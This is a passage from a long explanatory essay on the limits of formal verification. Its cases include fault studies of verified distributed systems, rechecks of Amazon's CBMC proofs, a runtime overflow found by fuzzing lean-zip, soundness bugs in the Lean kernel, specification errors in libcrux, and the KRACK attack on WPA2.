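3. *B* reads `key` and gets "Request".
4. *B* sets `key-effect` to "Reply".
5. The network delivers a second copy of *A*'s first update to *C*'s server, which applies it and changes `key` back to "NA".
6. *C* reads `key-effect` and gets "Reply", then reads `key` and gets "NA".

*C* can see the reply but not the request that caused it, which violates causal consistency. As a safeguard, each update carries a list of the updates it depends on, and the server waits until it has applied those before applying the update. The late copy passes this check because the server applied its dependencies long ago.

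The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the shim layer used UDP, which can lose, duplicate and reorder packets. The developers replied that causal consistency holds whenever the network behaves as the model assumes. They suggested several fixes, including replacing UDP and adding acknowledgements.

One of Verdi's crashes happened inside code generated from verified code. When a server recovers from a failure, the leader builds a list of the log entries that server missed. The function that builds the list calls itself once per entry, and each unfinished call uses stack memory. With more than 500,000 entries, the stack overflows and the leader crashes. The recovering server could then crash the other servers one by one. Rocq's logic has no stack limit, so the function is correct there, much as Bentley's binary search was correct for unbounded integers. The researchers thought this bug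 would be difficult to fix because the proof would have to account for memory use.

The faults in the specifications and tools did not make the current servers misbehave, but they could have let a broken version pass verification. To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed. The fault in the build tool was worse, because the tool would accept even a program that asserted "false". It stopped reading after the verifier's summary, which listed no errors, and missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed.

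None of the 16 faults was in the protocols, although the researchers looked for faults there. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, while one mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

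They also built a set of tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet. It detects 13 of the 16 faults without testing the verified code. It misses the stack overflow, the Chapar check that is always true and the interrupted verifier.

### Checking Amazon's proofs with a second tool

Amazon's engineers had verified aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures that much of the company's other software uses. They used CBMC, a *bounded* model checker, which covers all executions but only up to a chosen size. For each function they wrote a *unit proof*, a short C program that does the following:

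1. It creates inputs with arbitrary values, often within a size limit.
2. It states what the function may assume about them.
3. It calls the function.
4. It asserts what should be true afterwards.

CBMC then searches for inputs that meet the assumptions and violate an assertion. It also looks for memory errors and integer overflow.

In *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues describe a year spent rechecking the library with other tools. They moved all 169 unit proofs, which cover over 20,000 lines of code, to SeaHorn, another bounded model checker. They also moved 153 to KLEE, which executes programs on symbolic values, and adapted 146 for random testing. They report finding no new bugs in the library but several errors in the specifications.

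One unit proof was for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large. The engineers had meant to assert that an error occurs only when *a* × *b* overflows, but they wrote the condition for *a* + *b*. CBMC took too long on the full range of inputs, so they had restricted *a* to 0 or the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1. For those two values the wrong condition never fails:

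- If *a* = 0, the product cannot overflow, so the program never reaches the assertion.
- If *a* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the product overflows when *b* is at least 2, and then the sum overflows too.

SeaHorn was fast enough to check every value of *a*, and it found a counterexample. One such pair is *a* = *b* = 2³³, whose product, 2⁶⁶, is too large even though the sum is only 2³⁴. The bound used earlier to make the check feasible had hidden the mistake in it.

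Amazon corrected the condition, but Priya and colleagues argue that the correction introduced another problem. When engineers compile the library for CBMC, a CBMC built-in replaces the multiplication code, and the new assertion uses the same built-in. The unit proof therefore compares the built-in with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

Another unit proof, for a function that swaps two entries in a queue, had "and" instead of "or" in the condition guarding an assertion. No values could satisfy the condition, so CBMC never evaluated the assertion, and the check was *vacuous*. The error had been there for at least two years. CBMC's coverage report showed that the line never ran, but apparently nobody noticed.

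A third error affected many unit proofs because it was in the shared definition of a valid byte buffer. A buffer's capacity is the memory set aside for it, and its length is how much of that memory it uses. The definition required enough memory for the length when it should have required enough for the capacity, so a buffer with a capacity of 100, a length of 0 and no memory counted as valid. Ordinary tests could not expose this, because every correct buffer also meets the weaker definition. Priya and colleagues found the error after changing their model of memory allocation so that requests could fail. Amazon then reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many related problems.

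*Verifying Verified Code* found no new bugs, but an appendix describes undefined behaviour in a library function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros. The function could give the wrong answer, depending on how the compiler optimises it. CBMC never examined this code, because the library substituted a special version of the function when compiled for CBMC. SeaHorn, which analyses the code as the compiler receives it, reported a violation. Priya and colleagues do not know whether the problem affects software in use.

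### lean-zip and 105 million test runs

Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about that same program. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved properties of it. The result, lean-zip, has this as one of its main theorems:

decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = ok(*d*), for every compression level *ℓ* and all data *d* of less than 2³⁰ bytes.

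The "ok" means that decompression succeeds. This *round-trip* theorem guarantees that compression loses no information. If two inputs *d*₁ and *d*₂ compressed to the same output at some level, decompressing that output would have to return both, so *d*₁ = *d*₂.

The theorem alone would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged, but lean-zip's further proofs about its compression format and checksums address this. More practically, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers showed a revised version that replaces the fixed one-gigabyte limit with a maximum output size set by the caller, and the theorem holds for data up to that size.

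*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used *fuzzing*, running the program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105,823,818 executions, with tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

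The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it found a serious one in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that all compiled Lean programs, including those proved correct, rely on for jobs such as allocating memory. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap around at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but it overflows, as in the binary search error, and the machine computes 23. The runtime then allocates about 23 bytes and lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, overwriting the memory beyond it.

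A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow. Its header gives a false size for the compressed data, and lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the header, passes that number to the runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. Nothing had been proved about the parser. A somewhat smaller false size, of several exabytes, does not cause an overflow, but the program runs out of memory and crashes. The standard `unzip` program checks the header and handles the same file without trouble.

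Lean's developers fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1. The April 2026 release notes describe new checks on memory-allocation arithmetic, so that a similar overflow elsewhere would stop the program rather than corrupt its memory.

People disagreed about whether any of this counts against verification. In a Hacker News discussion of the blog post (bumbledraven, 2026), ctmnt objected that the post's title was misleading because nobody had found a bug in the proven code. The post makes the same distinction and calls the absence of memory faults in the application code "the remarkable one" of its results. But it also quotes publicity that presented lean-zip as verified from end to end. Someone who opens a malicious ZIP file runs the unproven parser and runtime along with the proven parts.

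The faults disprove the claim that lean-zip as a whole had no implementation bugs, but they do not contradict any of its theorems. If anything, the parser crash is a reason to prove more about the software.

It is harder to say how much the proofs contributed to the good result. Lean checks types and array bounds, which prevents many memory errors even in code without proofs. The parser had no proofs, and it had no memory corruption of its own either. The agent was also looking mainly for crashes and memory errors, while the round-trip theorem is about getting the right data back.

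### Few users and no control group

Tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*N*, so after 105.8 million runs without a failure, one could be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3 in 100 million.

That figure would apply to lean-zip's users only if their files resembled the fuzzers' inputs, and an attacker's files would not. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurs for only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes. Uniformly random sizes would almost never include one of them, so testers catch such bugs by deliberately trying extreme values. A fault triggered by a less obvious value could go undetected for far more than 105 million runs.

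The tests were also short compared with the life of a widely used program. The overflow in Java's binary search took about nine years to surface, while lean-zip was tested for a weekend. Fonseca and colleagues describe IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar as research prototypes, while the four unverified systems in their study had large teams and a great many users who reported bugs. They therefore warn against comparing the 16 faults with the 555. Csmith tested CompCert for much longer, but only with the kinds of program it generates.

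Measuring what a proof contributes would require two versions of the same program, one verified and one not, built by similar teams to the same requirements and tested in the same way. The team without a proof should also spend the equivalent effort on testing and review, which could remove many bugs too. None of the four studies compared two such versions. The Csmith study comes closest, because it tested all the compilers with the same generator. For aws-c-common there is no unverified library to compare, so the second check cannot show how many bugs the first one prevented.

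The locations of the faults are more informative than the totals. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisers, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols. Unverified software had many bugs in the same kinds of components.

### When the proof checker is wrong

All these results depend on the proof checker working. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a bug by publishing a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* contrasts it with Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of the same theorem.

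Each operation in Lean has a logical definition, which people reason about, and compiled code, which runs. In an extreme case of one text operation, the definition gave an empty string while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Lean lets users settle a question by running compiled code instead of working through the definition. Trail of Bits answered the same question both ways and got a contradiction, from which any statement follows in ordinary logic.

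The fault was outside Lean's proof-checking kernel. A user who relies on compiled code adds the compiler and runtime to the trusted computing base. Lean lists that extra assumption when asked which axioms a theorem depends on. The developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement within five days.

Other faults were in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean kernel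 bug was reported. Lean's developers fixed the kernel too, and Lean's July 2026 release notes advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to keep both programs up to date.

A second checker helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Separately written checkers can also make the same mistake. Lean's September 2026 release notes describe three more ways to prove a false statement, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after searching for them with the company's internal models. The checker nanoda rejected the known exploits of one but accepted a false proof based on another. The third depended on Lean's runtime and did not affect checkers built without it.

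All three bugs needed specially constructed input, so Lean's developers consider them a risk for people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not for people who compile only their own. Proofs written by AI agents may also count as untrusted, given how Kumar's came about. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which checks seL4's proofs.

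## The libcrux cryptographic library: wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

A proof checker can reject a false proof only if someone runs it on that proof. In libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, the default build skipped some proofs, and one of the skipped proofs contained a false statement for almost a year. The library's formal specification also contained mistakes, although the code it described was correct.

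The company Cryspen develops libcrux, which takes some of its code from HACL\*, an older verified library whose code also runs in Firefox and Linux. Cryspen wrote the rest directly in Rust, including ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are American standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM in the part of its protocol that keeps renewing encryption keys. Signal also uses another Cryspen library, hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key.

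The copy of Cryspen's *libcrux* in Firefox's source tree is titled "the formally verified crypto library". A more recent introduction, also called *libcrux*, more carefully describes the library as a pre-release that includes verified code. In it, the maintainers ask anyone who wants to use the library in production to contact them first.

### From Rust to F*

Cryspen verifies its Rust code with hax, which translates each Rust function into a function in the proof assistant F\*. Developers then state what must be true before the function runs (a *precondition*) and what must be true afterwards (a *postcondition*). F\* generates the conditions to be proved and passes most of them to the automatic solver Z3.

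Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, demonstrate this on a function that finds the remainder of a number *x* after division by 3329. The function avoids an actual division, because the time a processor takes to divide can reveal something about a secret number. It computes

*q* = ⌊(20159·*x* + 2²⁵) / 2²⁶⌋, and then *r* = *x* − 3329·*q*.

Dividing by a power of two only requires shifting bits, which takes the same time for every number. For *x* = 10,000, *q* is 3 and *r* is 13, the correct remainder.

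F\* first proves that no step overflows. With some help from a person, it then proves that *r* and *x* leave the same remainder for every *x* between −2²⁶ and 2²⁶. It would also reject a version that used Rust's ordinary remainder operation, because the F\* model doesn't define that operation for secret numbers. The same analysis led Cryspen to find a timing bug in its own code and then similar bugs in other companies' implementations.

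These proofs are about the F\* translation. They carry over to the Rust program if hax translates it faithfully and if the F\* libraries that describe Rust's built-in operations are accurate. Those libraries are handwritten, and Bhargavan and colleagues said they need careful auditing.

### Kobeissi's audit

Nadim Kobeissi is a cryptographer at Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs.

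The paper is a preprint that Kobeissi revised 16 times between February and June 2026. He is in an open dispute with Cryspen, which later versions of his writing call "CE Labs", and his company has a competing product, hpke-ng, which it benchmarks against hpke-rs. Still, he gives file names and line numbers for the faults, and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

The faults in the unverified code resemble those in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues tested. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes one that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025. The same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two kinds of Arm computer. On processors that lack a particular instruction, the replacement code passed on the wrong arguments, which corrupted the results of a hash function. According to Kobeissi, a separate byte-order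 bug caused decryption failures in Signal.

The fault in hpke-rs was an integer overflow. The library numbers the messages in a session and uses each number to derive a value that must never repeat. It stored the number in 32 bits, but its overflow check compared the number with a limit too large for 32 bits to hold. After about 4.3 billion messages in one session, the count would return to zero and the values would repeat, which can let an eavesdropper recover messages. The fix replaced ordinary addition with addition that reports overflow.

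Two more faults were in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), one doubled a constant. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the numbers in part of a signature must stay below 130,994, but the code set the limit at 262,066. The signature's encoding cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. Someone with a valid signing key could therefore make signatures that libcrux accepts and other implementations reject. Cryspen had listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mainly low-level arithmetic and encoding, but the list did not include the functions that create and check signatures.

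The four faults in specifications and proofs were as follows:

| Part of the library | What the standard requires | What the F* file stated |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM decompression | Add 2ᵈ⁻¹ before dividing by 2ᵈ | Add 1664 before dividing by 2ᵈ |
| ML-KEM encryption | Convert a product back to ordinary form, then add the error terms | Add the error terms without converting |
| ML-KEM decoding of 12-bit numbers | Results range from 0 to 4095 | Every result fits in one bit, so it is 0 or 1 |
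| ML-DSA multiplication of *x* and *y* | *x*·*y* | *x*·*x* |

The Rust code was correct in all four cases. For the encryption step, the English comment above the function was also correct, and only the formal annotation next to it was wrong.

### The wrong constant in decompression

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To shorten its messages, it compresses each number to *d* bits, where *d* depends on the part of the message. Decompression scales a *d*-bit number *y* back up:

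Decompress(*y*) = 3329·*y* / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Division of whole numbers on a computer rounds down. A program that needs the nearest whole number adds half the divisor first, so the correct formula is

⌊(3329·*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

For *d* = 1 and *y* = 1, this gives (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665, the value that the standard requires and the Rust code computes. The F\* specification added 1664 instead of 1. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* shows that it therefore gave (3329 + 1664) / 2, which rounds down to 2496. For *y* = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0.

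The constant 1664 is right for compression, which divides by 3329, but the specification used it for both operations from its first version in August 2024.

The mistake is large. ML-KEM uses *d* = 1 for the secret, sending a 0 as the number 0 and a 1 as the number 1665. Encryption deliberately adds small random errors, and the recipient reads anything from 833 to 2496 as a 1 and everything else as a 0. The correct values are far from these cut-offs, but the specification gives 832 and 2496, where an error of +1 would flip either bit. A program that followed the specification would have failed the first time someone encrypted a message and tried to decrypt it. Cryspen does run standard tests on libcrux, but they test the Rust code and not the specification.

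The wrong constant makes the specification disagree with the standard on every input when the compression level *d* is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When *d* is 11, it changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and 0 is not one of them. Symbolic Software says that the two disagree on every input at every level ML-KEM uses, which is wrong for *d* = 11.

### Why nobody noticed

A proof was supposed to show that the Rust code for encryption and decryption matched the specification of decompression. But Cryspen had put the module containing that proof on a list called `ADMIT_MODULES`. F\* accepts the statements in listed modules without proof and never passes them to Z3.

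Symbolic Software argues that even if Cryspen had completed and checked all the proofs, they would only have shown that the code matches the wrong mathematics. But the code does not match it, so the proof would have failed in F\*, and the developer would have had to find out why.

The false statement about 12-bit numbers dates from March 2025, when a Cryspen developer wrote new lemmas to replace some admitted proofs. The lemma for 10-bit numbers was correct, but the developer apparently copied the 12-bit one from the 1-bit version and didn't change the bound. F\* would have rejected it, but the module was on another list, `SLOW_MODULES`, and by default the build system admits everything on that list. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automated job that ever turned on the full check.

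The project's status file listed "yes" three times for this module, including once for correctness. But a comment at the top of the module gave its status as "lax", meaning that F\* had checked the types but not the proofs. A user who read only the status file would have concluded that Cryspen had proved the module correct.

Cryspen presumably skipped these modules because they took too long to check. Developers rerun the proofs whenever they change the code, so a slow module delays everyone. A team can reasonably skip slow proofs during the day if it runs them at night or before each release. Without that later run, skipped proofs look the same in the build's output as proofs that passed, and they can be false from the start or become false later without anyone finding out. Someone had already written these proofs, which is usually considered the main effort in verification, and only the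 computer time to check them remained.

It is less certain how much of the library this affected. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly sides with Kobeissi, reports that the build checks proofs for 58.4% of the ML-KEM code. It adds that the build accepts all the code for Neon, the vector instructions on Arm processors, without checking proofs. Cryspen had not claimed that the Neon code was verified. Its *libcrux ml kem*, the introduction to a July 2025 release, lists the portable version and the version for Intel's AVX2 instructions among the verified code, but not the Neon version.

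The multiplication error in ML-DSA went undetected for a different reason. The function's definition in F\* wrongly squared *x*. F\* also had about five statements of the function's properties, for example that multiplying by zero gives zero, and treated them as axioms because nobody had proved them. These axioms contradicted the definition, but the developers had configured F\* to hide the definition from Z3, so Z3 used only the axioms and could not detect the contradiction.

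Symbolic Software's conclusion that Z3 would accept incorrect code because it reasons from false premises seems too strong. The axioms are false of the squaring function but true of actual multiplication, which is what the processor performs, so proofs that use only the axioms may well be sound. But a proof that also uses the function's definition could derive both 3 × 0 = 9 and 3 × 0 = 0, and anything follows from a contradiction. Trying to prove the axioms from the definition would have exposed the mistake immediately.

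### When the translation differs from the program

All of these faults were in what people wrote in F\* or in proofs that F\* skipped. Kobeissi (2026) separately claims in *Verification Facade* that hax's F\* translation can differ from the Rust program even when F\* checks every proof. Symbolic Software's summary of the paper, *The Verification Facade*, explains that hax works in 35 phases, each of which removes a Rust feature, such as loops or mutable variables. Nobody has proved that these phases preserve the program's meaning.

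One of his examples is overflow. hax models the *debug build* of a Rust program, which developers usually test and which stops with an error when a sum is too large. Users get the *release build*, which is faster and by default lets the sum wrap around.

One libcrux function adds two lists of 256 signed 32-bit integers, element by element. F\* cannot prove that the additions never overflow, because for some inputs they do. The developers therefore added a precondition that *b*₁ + *b*₂ must be less than 2³¹, where the numbers in one list lie between −*b*₁ and *b*₁ and those in the other between −*b*₂ and *b*₂. If a caller violates this precondition by passing lists that both have 1,500,000,000 in the same position, the debug build stops when the addition overflows. The release build instead wraps the sum to −1,294,967,296 and continues, which never happens in the model.

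This matters only if some caller can break the precondition. F\* checks every call from verified code and rejects any that might break it, so the two builds behave the same in a fully verified program. Nothing checks calls from unverified code, and libcrux has a lot of it. Kobeissi therefore classes this as a conditional gap. Bhargavan and colleagues had already described the difference between debug and release builds in their 2024 article.

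His other example is bit rotation. Rotating the eight bits 10010110 left by one place gives 00101101, with the leftmost bit moving to the right end. The cipher ChaCha20 scrambles data by rotating 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. In the F\* library that comes with hax, rotation had a name and a type but no definition, so F\* could prove only that rotating a 32-bit number yields another 32-bit number. Symbolic Software counted 113 operations that the libraries declare this way, about 19% of the model of integers.

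According to Symbolic Software, F\* would therefore verify the cipher equally well with the wrong rotation amounts. That is true of a proof that the program never crashes, which doesn't involve the amounts. But if the specification of the cipher uses the same undefined function, F\* can prove that the code matches the specification only if both use the same amounts, because it cannot derive that rotating by 15 places equals rotating by 16. Such a proof would still not show that the function rotates anything, just as Cohn's proof for the Viper chip did not show that the arithmetic was right. HACL\* avoids this gap by defining rotation in terms of simpler operations.

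Symbolic Software also confirmed by experiment that F\* rejects a function whose body violates its postcondition, and says hax provides real verification for simple arithmetic and loops with a fixed range. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), who are independent users of hax, cite the semantic gaps and report that they used it only on such functions, where they consider the translation reliable.

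Cryspen has since changed hax considerably. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) introduces a new route from Rust to Lean, built on a separate translation tool called Aeneas, while translation to F\* still uses the old engine. During 2026 the company also extended its models of Rust's core library, which both routes use, and improved the tests that compare the models with Rust. When a translation fails, the new version reports an error to the build system, so an automated check can catch it. On the Lean route, hax generates the theorem to be proved with the placeholder "sorry", which developers have to replace with a proof.

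### Cryspen's account

Cryspen replied to the first findings on 12 February 2026, before Kobeissi had published any of the four faults in specifications and proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that a library that uses formal verification can still have bugs, and that the guarantees for libcrux cover only its verified modules. Users also have to trust F\*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He took the blame for the bug that Valsorda reported, which was in code that never ran on the newer Arm machines he used for testing.

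Bhargavan's main evidence for verification is the record of HACL\*, which he helped to create. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F\*, from which a compiler generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of supporting C code have no proofs. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the supporting code, such as in its handling of byte order on computers the project did not test. Bhargavan reports that the large verified components have stayed free of bugs.

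This is the project's own count, as with seL4, but mainstream projects have used and reviewed the code for years. If the count is accurate, most of the known bugs came from a part of the library about 1% the size of the generated code. The two specification errors are more troubling than those in libcrux because the code contained the same mistakes, so the proofs succeeded and the HACL\* team later had to change both the code and the proofs.

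Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software responded within days by citing the three ML-KEM faults and called the statement false. The disagreement is partly about what counts as verified code. If "verified" means "checked", Bhargavan's statement is true, because none of the faults was in Rust code that F\* had checked. But by that definition the module with the false lemma was not verified, and its entries in the status file were wrong. Cryspen also told developers in *libcrux 0.0.3* that most of the code in libcrux was formally verified.

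Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen runs verification automatically and that any change "must reverify all the code before being merged". This is harder to reconcile with the build files. Symbolic Software found that the automated runs never included the slow modules. Perhaps both accounts describe the same job, which finishes successfully because F\* admits the modules on the lists without checking their proofs.

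The two sides also fought over how to disclose the bugs. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then merged the same fixes a few days later under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the company and be patient while it investigates. On 4 March Cryspen merged fixes for the two faults in the ML-DSA signature check, this time crediting the person who found them. According to flyingpenguin, the company had filed its own public security advisories by 25 March, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

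Cryspen started revising its documentation the week Bhargavan replied. Its introduction to libcrux now says that a "verified" badge for code checked with hax means that "most (or all)" of the default code has proofs, and refers readers to more detailed notes for each part of the library.

### Amazon's library

Kobeissi compares libcrux with AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, parts of which also have machine-checked proofs. He finds the same types of failure in both, but argues that the projects differ in how they handle them, particularly in whether they document the limits systematically, run the proofs automatically and state clearly what the proofs cover.

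Amazon takes its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code from two open-source projects, mlkem-native and mldsa-native. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) describes the proofs for both. The projects use CBMC, the bounded model checker that Amazon applied to aws-c-common, to prove memory safety and type safety for the C code. There are 191 of these proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA. The projects use the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the hand-optimised assembly computes the right result, stays within its memory and takes no longer for one secret than for another. There are 36 of these proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA.

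The C proofs therefore have a more modest goal than Cryspen set for its Rust code. They would not catch a wrong rounding constant in C, since adding 1664 is as memory-safe as adding 1. Amazon would have to find such a mistake by testing.

The documentation for mlkem-native sorts the ways in which its proofs could mislead into three questions, each of which applies to libcrux:

- Does the specification capture what people want to say about the real system? For ML-KEM decompression in libcrux, it did not.
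- Does the formal model reflect the real system? An F\* model in which overflow always stops the program does not reflect a release build.
- Is the formal argument trustworthy? An argument that relies on an unchecked lemma about 12-bit numbers is not.

Publishing these questions shows users where to look, though it doesn't answer them. Testing can help with the first, because a test based on the standard does not depend on the formal specification. Symbolic Software released such tests for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in March 2026, and its *Crucible* (2026) describes 1,296 test runs on 15 implementations, including libcrux, mlkem-native and AWS-LC. However, these tests check running code and would have found nothing wrong with libcrux's decompression. Someone would have had to run them on the specification to catch the wrong constant.

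Amazon's team has also found that proofs are becoming less work to write. The team wrote all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. One of them took about 2,800 lines to cover 150 lines of code that draws random numbers and discards those outside the permitted range. For ML-DSA, the engineers had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 draft the proofs, using the ML-KEM proofs as a pattern. With a person steering the model, the proof for the corresponding ML-DSA code took a week. Kostic and Chapman don't report how long the handwritten proofs took, so it isn't clear how much work this saved.

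## Proofs about a design: the WPA2 Wi-Fi handshake and Monad's reserve balance

The proofs for seL4 and libcrux are about code. People can also prove things about a design, even before anyone has written code for it. These proofs are usually much shorter, and they can catch mistakes that every faithful implementation would share. But they cover only the parts of the design that the model includes, and they do not cover the code.

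Both limits have mattered in practice. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake behind most Wi-Fi networks was secure. In 2017, other researchers broke it by exploiting a part of the design that the model left out. In 2025, a company proved that users of the Monad blockchain could always pay their fees. A test machine later crashed because its code did not follow the design used in the proof.

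### How a device joins a Wi-Fi network

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi access point, such as a home router. It belongs to the IEEE 802.11 standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages. A device that joins the network already shares a secret with the access point, which on a home network comes from the password. The two use a *four-way handshake* to derive a fresh session key *K* from this secret. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, describe the four messages:

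1. The access point sends a random number *A*.
2. The device picks its own random number *S* and computes *K* from the secret, *A* and *S*. It sends *S* with a code that only someone who knows *K* can produce.
3. The access point computes *K* too and checks the code. It then sends the *group key*, which encrypts broadcasts to every device on the network.
4. The device *installs* both keys, meaning that it starts to encrypt with them, and sends a confirmation. The access point then installs *K*.

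Encryption also needs a *nonce*, a number that must never repeat with the same key. The device sets the nonce to 0 when it installs *K* and adds 1 for each message.

A repeated nonce is dangerous because the key and nonce together determine a string of random-looking bits *k*, which the device combines with a message *m* to encrypt it: *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ encrypted with the same key and nonce use the same *k*, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. An attacker who can guess *m*₁ can then work out *m*₂ without knowing the key, and a lot of network traffic is easy to guess.

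### The 2005 proof and the 2017 attack

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the WPA2 handshake correct in a logic designed for combining proofs about separate protocols. The proof showed that the device and the access point each verify the other's identity, and that no attacker learns the session key. According to Vanhoef's slides *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), researchers had separately proved the encryption protocol secure, and for over a decade nobody found an attack apart from guessing the password.

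Then Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), showed how to make a device repeat its nonces. Their attack, KRACK, exploits the rule for lost messages. If the access point receives no confirmation, it assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again. A device that follows the standard responds to the second copy by installing the keys again, which resets the nonce to 0. An attacker positioned between the two can cause this deliberately:

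1. The attacker passes on the first three messages. The device installs *K*, sends message 4 and starts encrypting data, counting its nonces up from 0.
2. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The access point sends message 3 again, and the attacker passes it on.
4. The device reinstalls *K* and encrypts new data with nonces it has already used.

The attacker can now decrypt and replay messages. With GCMP, one of the three encryption methods WPA2 allows, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

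The attacker never learns *K*, and the device and the access point really are talking to each other. Vanhoef and Piessens accepted that their attack did not violate the properties proved in 2005. The model had no event for installing a key, so nobody could use it to check whether a device might install the same key twice. The handshake proof and the encryption proof were both correct, but the combination was insecure because the encryption depends on nonces never repeating, which the handshake proof did not guarantee.

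According to the abstract of the 2005 paper, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". Resending a lost message is one such strategy, so the proof covered the situation KRACK exploits, but only for the secrecy of the key and the identity of the two parties. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptographer's blog post about the attack, says that researchers had formally analysed the handshake "for some definition of the term", and adds that this is meant literally, because definitions matter so much in formal analysis.

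The problem was worse on devices that cleared the session key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggests. A Wi-Fi program common on Linux did this, as did Android from version 6. When message 3 arrived again, they installed the cleared memory as the key, which was now all zeros, so anyone could decrypt the traffic. The theorem about *K* still held, since *K* remained secret, but the device was no longer using *K*.

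Vanhoef found the fault while rereading OpenBSD's handshake code, when he noticed the function call that installs the key each time message 3 arrives. The fix is in the same part of the program. A patched device sends the same handshake messages at the same times as an unpatched one but does not reinstall a key it is already using. A model that contains only the handshake messages is therefore the same for a vulnerable device and a patched one.

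### A model that can reproduce the attack

Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 model and point out that any one of them would have been enough to hide KRACK:

- The model did not include the properties of the encryption, so a repeated nonce would have done no harm in it.
- The only counter it included was the group key's sequence number, which it took to increase every time. That is false for devices that follow the standard.
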